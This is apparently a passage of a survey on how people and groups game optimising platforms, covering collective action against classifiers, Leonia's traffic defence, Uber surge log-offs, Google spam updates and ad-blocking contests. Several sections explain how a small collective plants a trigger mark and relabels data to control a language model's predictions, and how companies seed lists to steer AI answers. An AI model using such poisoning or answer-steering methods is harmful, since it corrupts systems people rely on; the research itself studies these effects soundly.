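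The closest evidence comes from the experiment with trained models, in which Mordo and colleagues switched to ranking methods the models had not trained on. The Mistral model trained on E5 won 60% of rounds under that method but only 27% to 29% under three others, while its best untrained rival won 20% to 25%. A second version, trained on Contriever, won between 44% and 58% under three unfamiliar methods. A change of ranking may remove most of a publisher's advantage or leave it largely intact, depending on which ranking method the publisher learned from. But these models could not retrain after the switch, whereas real publishers adapt after a search update, and the platform did not choose the new method to counter them.

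## Outside agents that act together

One person among thousands has almost no effect on what a platform learns, so that person can do no better than respond to the system as it stands. A group that coordinates can change the system itself. If the platform retrains on the group's data, the group in effect commits to a behaviour and the platform responds, so people who would be followers individually become the leader as a group. They can benefit from this, as the agents in Zrnic and colleagues' regression did by holding back together.

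### Protecting people from an optimising system

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) starts from the harm that optimising systems do to people whose interests they leave out. Economists call such harms *externalities*. For example, the navigation app Waze, which finds fast routes for its users, may send them through a small town when a highway is busy, and the residents have to put up with the traffic. Leonia, a New Jersey town near a bridge into New York City, briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal.

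Kulynych and colleagues measure an externality by comparing the system an operator chooses, using its own idea of what benefits people, with the one it would choose if it knew the true benefit to everyone affected. The externality is the difference in true benefit between the two. Even a well-meaning operator can cause a large one by misjudging its users' needs or overlooking people who don't use the system. An operator that profits from shifting harm onto others has no reason to correct it.

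A *protective optimization technology*, or POT, lets people affected by a system reduce its harm without the operator's help, usually by changing the system's inputs. To design one, Kulynych and colleagues work out how the system would re-optimise after each possible set of changes, then look for the changes that do the most good for the least effort. In this calculation, the affected people act as a Stackelberg leader and the platform is the follower.

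They applied this to a map of Leonia with 251 junctions and 661 stretches of road. Crossing the town takes about 4 minutes, and they assume that Waze sends drivers through it whenever the highway takes longer, which happens when highway speeds fall below about 31 mph. The town can slow its own streets with speed bumps, lower speed limits or extra stop signs. An algorithm finds the minimum total length of street the town must slow to make every route through it unattractive. If the town can slow each street by up to 25%, it can keep the traffic out until highway speeds fall to 26 mph. If it can slow each street by up to 75%, it can keep the traffic out until they fall to 19 mph. The residents' own trips also take longer, and the traffic probably moves to another town. These figures come from map data, not from a trial.

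A town council can do this alone, but the other worked example needs a group. Kulynych and colleagues simulated a bank that trains its model on 800 German loan records and wrongly refuses some applicants who have little money in their accounts. Volunteers with similar profiles, whom the bank does accept, take out and repay loans, and the retrained model treats such applicants more favourably. Ten well-chosen loans, equal to 1.25% of the original training data, led to nine fewer wrongful refusals in the target group, or seven fewer when other people also took out loans before the retraining.

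But the bank also accepted more people who would not repay, especially from the seventh added loan onwards. The simulation assumes that the volunteers can see the bank's training data, or something close to it. Kulynych and colleagues also doubt that easier credit always helps poor borrowers, who tend to get the most expensive loans.

### How large a group has to be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) derives how large a group must be to influence a classifier. The group, called a *collective*, makes up a fraction α of the population. Its members change their data according to a shared plan, and the platform trains on the mixture of their data and everyone else's.

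A collective may try to *plant a signal*, that is, to teach the classifier to link a mark to a label. For example, freelancers might add an unusual symbol to their résumés so that the platform classifies anyone with that symbol as a software developer. Each member adds the mark and changes the label on their own training record to the target label. The collective's success, S, is the share of the population who would get the target label if they added the mark.

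Hardt and colleagues prove a lower bound on S, and corrected one part of it in a 2024 revision. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, give it in this form:

S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε)

- ξ is the share of records outside the collective that already carry the mark.
- Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the target label among those records.
- ε measures how far the platform's classifier is from the best possible one, for which ε is 0.

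Suppose there are 100,000 résumés and the classifier is the best possible. Suppose also that the mark appears by chance in one of every 1,000 résumés, and that among these another label leads the target label by 50 percentage points. About 100 résumés outside the collective then carry the mark, and they give the other label a lead of about 50 examples. If the collective has 500 members, or 0.5% of the population, that lead can cancel out at most 50 of their examples, or 10%, so the collective's success is at least 90%. If ε is 0.1 instead, the collective needs about 0.7% of the population.

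The group must be much larger if its members can't change their labels. In that case, only members who already have the target label add the mark, and the bound depends on how likely that label is for each kind of résumé. If that probability is never below 10% and the other numbers stay the same, 90% success requires 9% of the population.

A collective may instead want to *erase* a signal, so that the platform ignores it. Video creators, for instance, might not want the length of a video to affect its ranking. They leave their features unchanged and give each record the label that is most likely given everything except the length. With the best possible classifier, success is at least 1 − 2τ(1 − α)/α, where τ is the average amount by which hiding the length changes the label probabilities. If τ is 0.02, about 29% of the population is enough for 90% success.

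To erase a signal, the members also need to know which labels are most likely. No single member has enough data to estimate this, but together they can estimate it by pooling their data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives methods for doing this and for calculating a lower bound on the collective's success.

### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with IT skills such as web development. Members of the simulated collective inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words in their résumés and changed the résumés' labels. The collective reliably controlled the model's predictions even when its members supplied less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

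When members changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in the target class, which was between 1% and 5% of all résumés, to get the model to include the target skill among its predictions. Even then, the model did not consistently rank that skill first. Giving some of the other résumés random labels made this method much more successful, because it weakened the patterns the collective had to compete with. Spacing the dashes anywhere from 10 to 50 words apart made little difference.

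If nobody outside the collective uses the mark, ξ is zero and the bound guarantees success to a collective of any size. The number of members needed in the experiments must therefore depend largely on how the model learns from a limited number of examples, which the theorem does not cover. More thoroughly trained models were easier to control, so a platform can unintentionally make itself more vulnerable to collectives by training its model well.

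### Drivers, shoppers and fans

Uber raises fares when an area has too few drivers for the demand, and passes part of the increase on to drivers. Three business researchers, Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson, studied how drivers take advantage of this by interviewing drivers in New York and London and analysing 1,012 posts from an online forum. Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers found to be fighting back against their algorithmic management* reports that they found drivers organising a mass log-off, with messages such as "Guys stay logged off until surge." The University of Warwick explains that the resulting shortage pushes up fares, and the drivers can then log back in. PBS's *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (2017) quotes the researchers' view that drivers use such methods to "regain their autonomy".

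Interviews and forum posts are good evidence that drivers organise log-offs and understand why they might work, but poor evidence of how often log-offs happen, how many drivers take part, or how far fares rise as a result. Drivers who switch off the app are not always acting together. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* describes research by Emma McDaid, who found drivers switching the app off and on at different times to confuse the algorithm.

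The drivers can lead because Uber's pricing system already responds quickly to the number of drivers available, so they don't have to wait for Uber to retrain anything.

Kulynych and colleagues list a similar tactic against low pay at the grocery delivery company Instacart, in which customers tip 22 cents in the app and give the worker cash at the door. According to Hardt and colleagues, social media users have shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, to keep the algorithm from promoting the originals. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues cite a 2021 newspaper report that Taylor Swift fans were exchanging tips on how to make her old album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new recording of it. These cases show people trying to steer a platform, but they show little about how much those people achieved.

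*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of fans who promote songs by changing the order of their playlists. One altered playlist has little effect, so the method depends on enough people joining in. In the study, the method left other users' recommendations largely unchanged, so a platform would have less reason to resist it than a campaign that made its service worse. People could also use the method for less welcome purposes. The researchers did not build an app to coordinate fans, leaving that for later work.

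### When the platform changes how it trains

The bound's weakest assumption is probably that the platform keeps training as before, whatever the collective does. A platform could easily find and delete a dash placed every 20 words, and the rarer a mark is, the more effective but also the more noticeable it becomes. A collective could use a more common mark to avoid detection, but it would then need more members. In the example with 100,000 résumés, raising the mark's natural frequency from 0.1% to 5% increases the required share of the population from 0.5% to 20%. Platforms also often assign the labels themselves, which rules out the strategy that needs the fewest members.

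Kulynych and colleagues expected operators to take countermeasures. They argue that these at least expose how much an operator depends on its power over people, but they also warn of an arms race that favours whoever has the most knowledge and resources. The people who most need protection may lose that race. A platform that tracks people through many channels is especially hard to influence, because people would have to change their data in every channel.

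In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) find that a collective's effective size depends strongly on an ordinary training choice, the learning algorithm. They study methods that try to improve results for whichever group the model serves worst. With fairness methods of this kind, a larger collective does not always have more influence, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning*. One likely reason is that the platform gives a group extra weight while its model predicts that group badly, and removes the extra weight once the model has learned the group's pattern.

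Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, test a stronger obstacle called *differential privacy*, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. During training, the platform caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. The cap weakens the collective's influence on the model, and the noise disrupts the model's training. With résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank marketing records alike, the stricter the privacy, the more members the collective needed to succeed almost every time.

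Stricter privacy also made the platform's own model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a platform can't use stricter privacy to block a determined collective without making its model uncompetitive. They found no specific evidence that platforms use privacy to block collectives, though large technology companies have cited it to justify excluding competitors. A collective's members may want some privacy too, since a model that leaks data could identify them. Solanki and colleagues use a simple cost model to show that a collective can therefore do best at an intermediate level of privacy, even though weaker privacy would make it easier to recruit enough people.

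So far, these studies mostly test platforms that train differently for reasons unrelated to the collective. They don't show what happens when a platform looks for a particular collective and removes its data, and the collective then tries something else.

### Collectives that get in each other's way

A popular platform may face several collectives at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two collectives. Collectives that succeeded almost every time on their own could drop to a success rate of about 25% when both were active.

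Some of these conflicts are easy to foresee, as when both collectives use the same symbol but want different labels. Others are accidental. In one test, two collectives with different symbols and different target labels still interfered with each other. Their symbols were so unusual that the software that prepares text for the model converted both into the same code. One collective then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With two more common symbols, having a second collective helped when both were small.

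The researchers also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings. Two groups that each promoted their own films helped each other, and so did two groups that each tried to push films down the rankings. A group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even when their members had very different tastes.

The planting bound shows how damaging a direct conflict can be. Suppose a rival collective with 250 members uses the same mark as the collective of 500 but gives it a different label. The rival's records cancel up to 250 of the larger collective's examples, on top of the 50 that outsiders already cancel. The guaranteed success rate falls from 90% to about 40%, and a rival with 500 members would reduce it to zero.

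A collective that foresaw a conflict might choose another mark, but it often won't know what others are planning. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives bounds that a collective can calculate with different amounts of information about the others, from none to a summary of their strategies. As in the earlier *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), the outcome depends on the collectives' sizes and how compatible their aims are.

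### Mistakes and free riders

A collective's own members can also undermine it. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues had some members use the wrong symbol and a random label. With 0.5% of the population taking part, enough of these mistakes cut success from nearly 100% to under 60%. Success fell much less when members got only the symbol wrong.

A collective with 0.25% of the population and a 10% error rate did better than one twice its size with a 40% error rate. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, the smaller collective had about 45 members who followed the plan correctly, and the larger one had about 60. The larger collective had more correct examples and still did worse, so its mistakes must have done harm. An organiser may gain more from clear instructions than from extra recruits. Clear instructions are hard to provide for fan groups, whose members use different devices and need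 different instructions for each.

These members tried to help and got it wrong. Others may prefer to let everyone else do the work. Hardt and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which joining costs c, a member gains S, and an outsider still gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile if S is greater than c/(1 − γ). Let c be 0.1, on a scale where complete success is worth 1:

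- If outsiders get 80% of the benefit, joining pays once success exceeds 50%. With the numbers from the résumé example, the bound guarantees this with about 100 members out of 100,000. Everyone else then has a reason to join, and the collective sustains itself.
- If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 200%, so joining never pays.

Below the threshold, somebody has to persuade or pay people to join. A planted signal may be especially vulnerable to free riding, because a freelancer who learns the symbol can add it after the platform has trained its model and get the full benefit. The collective can try to keep the symbol secret, but that gets harder as more people join.

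Log-offs are harder still to sustain. A driver who stays online while the others wait can collect the higher fares without giving up any work, and may do better than those who take part. If enough drivers stay online for this reason, the shortage never develops. Sellers who defend themselves jointly against a marketplace owner can fall back on individual protection when one of them defects, but drivers whose log-off fails have lost the fares they could have earned.

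## What has happened in web search and ad blocking

Google and the publishers who try to manipulate its rankings have been adapting to each other for decades, partly in public. In January 2011, Google wrote that plain web spam had declined and that attention had shifted to content farms, sites with shallow or low-quality text. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Forecloses On Content Farms With “Panda” Algorithm Update*, Google first acted against sites that copied other people's text, which changed the results for slightly over 2% of queries. A larger update, later called Panda, followed in February. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) explains that the update lowered the ranking of sites that copied others or added little for users, and that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. In April 2012, the Penguin update acted against sites that took part in link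 schemes or stuffed their pages with keywords.

Language models later made shallow pages almost free to produce. In September 2023, Google dropped the words "written by people" from its guidance on helpful content. Lily Ray, a search consultant, recalls in Search Engine Journal that many people took this as permission to publish AI-written pages in bulk. Six months later, Google banned three practices:

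- *Scaled content abuse* means publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings.
- *Site reputation abuse* means placing outside content on a trusted site to exploit its standing.
- *Expired domain abuse* means buying a lapsed web address to exploit the reputation it built up under its previous owner.

The bans came with a core update, a broad revision of Google's ranking systems, which ran from 5 March to 19 April 2024 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*). Google said the update reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, a figure that depends on Google's own measure of quality.

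On 15 May 2026, Google updated its policy pages to say that its spam rules also cover AI-generated answers in search. In its *Latest documentation updates*, Google called this a clarification, which implies that the rules already applied. Google had launched AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of many results pages, in the United States two years earlier.

### A year of product reviews

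The dates of policy changes don't show whether the policies worked. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured what search engines returned. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. They first collected results in August 2022, then did so about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that time.

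The researchers focused on affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. These links are legitimate, but they give a site a reason to pursue a high rank instead of testing products. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a simple text-matching formula on a fixed collection of web pages.

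| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Google (via Startpage)** | 29% | 9% |
| **Bing** | 42% | 23% |
| **DuckDuckGo** | 41% | 31% |
| **ChatNoir** | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the collection that ChatNoir searches had affiliate links. On average, pages that the commercial engines ranked higher had more affiliate links and more repetitive text. ChatNoir probably did better partly because nobody tries to manipulate it. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest this explanation among others, such as its smaller collection and weaker ability to find reviews.

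The researchers expected to see one of three patterns over the year: search engines losing to spam, search engines winning, or spam repeatedly leaving the results and coming back. The third pattern fitted best. Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update, and some lower-quality review sites disappeared for a while and then returned. The researchers also tracked the number of affiliate links that only the top 5% of pages exceeded. In Google's results, this number fell sharply after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023, but affiliate pages slowly returned in between.

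"Is Google Getting Worse?" calls the effect of Google's updates noticeable but "mostly short-lived". Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, while the text on the pages became more repetitive on all the search engines. The results therefore did not return to where they started, unlike the filter and the spammer in the simple cycle of best responses.

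The timing is only rough evidence of cause. The largest change came between the first two collections, nine weeks apart, and Google released two relevant updates in that gap. Bing's number fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bing says less about its updates, so the researchers could not tell whether it had cracked down on spam or benefited from Google's updates, which may have led some spammers to close their sites. Product reviews are also an unusually tempting target, so other kinds of search may have less of this spam.

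Some spam sites began as seemingly legitimate review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products. Others had probably changed hands or been hijacked. This pattern resembles the two-phase plan against a mean-based learner, which also exploits a favourable history. But the researchers saw only the pages, so they could not tell whether anyone had planned the switch from the start.

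### Predicting the next update

Ray argues that Google usually gives hints before it acts. Her list includes these examples:

| Hint | What followed |
|---|---|
| January 2011: Google's Matt Cutts writes that people want stronger action on content farms | Panda, the next month |
| March 2012: Cutts says that Google is working on a penalty for "over-optimized" sites | Penguin, the next month |
| July 2018: Google's instructions to its human quality raters put more emphasis on reputation | a major core update, 12 days later |
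| January 2025: the instructions add mass-produced content to the lowest-quality category | a core update, seven weeks later |
| May 2026: Google states that its spam rules cover AI answers | a core update, six days later |

She also counted four spam updates in 2026 by early October, compared with one in all of 2025, and noted that the time between them was shrinking. The log that Google keeps of its updates supports her, together with the dates of the September update in Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026):

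| Spam update began | Time to roll out | Days since the previous one began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 26 days, 15 hours | – |
| 24 March 2026 | 19 hours, 30 minutes | 210 |
| 24 June 2026 | 2 days, 1 hour | 92 |
| 18 August 2026 | 2 days, 16 hours | 55 |
| 24 September 2026 | 13 days, 16 hours | 37 |

The trend did not last, since continuing it required another spam update to begin by the end of October, and none had begun by 10 November. The number of updates is also a poor measure of effort. The four in 2026 took about 19 days in total to roll out, while the one in 2025 took almost 27.

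The list of hints is weaker evidence than the count, because Ray started from major updates and looked back for warnings. That method leaves out hints that led to nothing and updates that came without a hint. Google's documentation log has 36 entries from January to early September 2026, so anyone looking back has many to choose from. None of the entries before the March spam update was about spam.

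Updates have also become so frequent that almost any hint of one will seem to come true. Between 24 March and 24 September 2026, Google never went more than 55 days without starting a core or spam update. A prediction that one would start within eight weeks would have been right on any day in that period, and a prediction of one within 30 days would have been right on two days out of three. The hints from 2011 and 2012 are more impressive because they named the target. But the people who acted on them were responding to an announcement, which takes less foresight than working out what Google would do.

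Forecasts published in advance are a fairer test. On 4 October 2026, Ray predicted that a very large update was close. On 15 October, Taylor published *96.8% Chance Of A Panda-Style Update Within A Month* (2026). Google began a core update 26 days later, on 10 November. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (2026), Taylor judges that he got the timing right and the content about half right, and he accepts that one success proves little. A forecast of some update within a month would have been right about two-thirds of the time, so the timing alone is weak evidence of skill.

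The content is hard to check because Google described the November change only as a regular update to show more relevant and satisfying results. *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (Southern, 2026) reports a chart by Ray of six sites whose sections of template-based pages lost visibility. The losses fit both forecasts, but six sites are too few to show what the update targeted. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Ray also has a commercial interest in the subject, since consultancies like hers sell help to sites that updates have hit.

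Site owners find it just as hard to explain an update afterwards. Search Engine Journal collected their theories about the August 2026 spam update. One owner suspected that Google could detect a hidden marker in AI-written text, and another thought the problem was mass production, whether people or AI wrote the pages. Others reported that their AI-written pages had risen in the rankings.

### Advance notice

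Publishers may soon have to guess less about when Google will make changes. The *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, sets minimum notice periods for changes that affect users in the United Kingdom. From 17 December 2026, Google must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can act on, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain.

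During the consultation, Google (2026) objected that some of the proposals from third parties could expose its systems to manipulation. The final rule allows for this risk. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google has to explain the aim of a change but not the signals it uses to score pages, and it may withhold information that would help people manipulate results. The bank in the earlier examples would be in a similar position if it had to announce that it was tightening its standards but could keep the new threshold secret.

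On 24 November, an hour after the November update finished, Google announced another core update for December. Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces December 2026 Core Update Ahead Of Rollout* (2026) notes that Google also stated the update's focus, which includes longer and more complex questions and personalised results. Google had not stated a focus for its other 2026 core updates. It had previously said it could not announce core updates in advance, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update* (2026). Google gave no start date for the December update, and a spokesperson said only that it was "not imminent".

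Publishers can now start to adapt before the new ranking is in place, because Google has given notice of it. This helps sites that want to comply and also sites that want to find a new trick. How much manipulators gain will depend on how precisely Google describes its aims.

### Manipulating AI answers

Companies often publish "best of" lists that put their own product first, hoping that AI systems will repeat the recommendation. Ray tested this with 100 queries about business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited such a list, 83% did not recommend the company that published it. A company can therefore get a citation, which is the payoff in the models of generated answers described earlier, and still gain nothing from it. The AI system may even use the page to recommend a competitor.

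Rijo also reports that Ray found a 38% fall in how often AI Overviews cited these lists. Ray takes this as a sign that Google has started to discount them. That is plausible, but citations could also have fallen because AI Overviews cited fewer sources overall or shifted to other kinds of sites for unrelated reasons.

Other forms of manipulation may be harder to stop. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that a Cornell Tech paper shows why the spam rules are difficult to enforce at the source. One likely obstacle is that the manipulation can happen on someone else's website. Ray describes companies that openly sell mentions and places in other sites' lists, usually without labelling them as paid. Google can demote a company's own pages, but to act against a paid mention, it has to distinguish that mention from an honest recommendation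 that may use the same words.

### Who has the last move in ad blocking

In ad blocking, the website is the platform, and the outside agent is a user whose software removes the ads. Most people who wrote about the contest expected it to escalate forever or to favour the websites. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, argued that it consists of three smaller contests and that users could hold the advantage in each:

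| Contest | Website's move | User's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the ad | Disguise it so that the blocker misses it | Recognise ads by what a person would see |
| Detecting the blocker | Check whether the ads have loaded | Hide the blocker from the page's code |
| Protecting the detector | Disguise the code that does the checking | Find that code and disable it |

There is no fourth contest, because browsers give a blocker more privileges than the code on a web page. The blocker can change or disable that code, which may evade the blocker but cannot switch it off.

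Users have the advantage in the first contest because American and European regulations require ads to be recognisable as ads. Traditional blockers rely on lists of thousands of rules that volunteers maintain by hand, and a website can defeat a rule by moving the ad to a new address. Storey and colleagues instead used the legal requirement to build a *perceptual* blocker, which ignores the page's code and looks for visible signs such as the word "Sponsored" or the advertising industry's standard icon. To escape it, advertisers would have to agree on a new way of labelling ads. The prototype had about 30,000 users within weeks of its release.

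In *Advances in Ad Blocking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) doubted that the new technique would end the arms race but expected it to give blockers the upper hand. Princeton CITP's *The future of ad blocking*, the researchers' own summary, likewise describes users as having the advantage and does not claim that the blocker is undefeatable. In 2019, Florian Tramèr and colleagues exposed a weakness in perceptual blocking by altering ads in ways that people would hardly notice but that fooled the blockers' image-recognition software. The law requires ads to be recognisable to people but does not require that software can recognise them.

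The most important assumption was that users control their browsers. Storey and colleagues acknowledged that a browser company funded by advertising might not welcome ad blockers, but they expected at least some browsers to allow blockers as long as users wanted them. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. Under Chrome's older rules for extensions, a blocker could examine each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Under the newer rules, called Manifest V3, a blocker has to give Chrome a limited list of instructions in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Google phased out the older extensions in 2024 and 2025, which ended Chrome's support for the blocker uBlock Origin, although its developer offers a simpler version that follows the new rules. Firefox continued to support the full version.

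YouTube, which Google also owns, has used two of the moves in the table. In 2023, it widened a campaign to detect ad blockers and stop videos from playing for people who used them. In 2024, the developer of SponsorBlock, a tool for skipping sponsored parts of videos, reported that YouTube was testing ads inserted into the video stream. A blocker can't stop such an ad by refusing a separate request, because the ad arrives as part of the video. The blocker would have to recognise the ad on screen and skip or cover it, much as Storey and colleagues proposed.

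They had also expected competition to discourage websites from treating users too harshly. This expectation is more convincing for a news site with many rivals than for YouTube, since many of YouTube's videos are not available elsewhere.

Their technical argument still holds for anyone who can choose or modify their own browser. But the browser's maker grants the extra privileges that give the blocker its advantage, and can also take them away. The 2017 model has two sides, users and publishers, and treats the browser's maker as neutral. Google controls both Chrome and YouTube, so it is both a browser maker and a publisher.

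### The limits of historical evidence

The dates of named updates are a poor measure of how quickly Google adapts. Search Engine Journal's *Date* (2026) cites Google's statements that it changes its search engine thousands of times a year and announces about ten of those changes. A publisher who revises a site every month is faster than Google if only the named updates matter, but much slower if the unannounced ones do too. Whether Google leads or follows depends on its relative speed, so the log of named updates cannot settle the question.

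In the search results that Bevendorff and colleagues collected, spam fell after updates and then recovered, but several kinds of behaviour could produce that pattern. The same publishers might have found new tricks, or new publishers might have arrived without knowing about the update. Google might also have loosened a filter that was catching too many good pages.

The results also don't show what either side expected. A spammer might set up a site expecting Google to remove it after two months, and earn enough in that time to make a profit. If Google does remove it then, the spammer has predicted Google correctly, but the data would look the same if the spammer had expected the site to last for years.

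Testing for an equilibrium would take information that neither record contains: what publishers would have earned from tactics they did not use, and how Google's results would have looked under rules it did not adopt. A collection of top-20 results omits even the pages that publishers tried and failed to get into the top 20. A quiet period would also be hard to interpret, because if publishers stopped trying to get around ad blockers for a year, they might have no better tactic left or might still be developing one.
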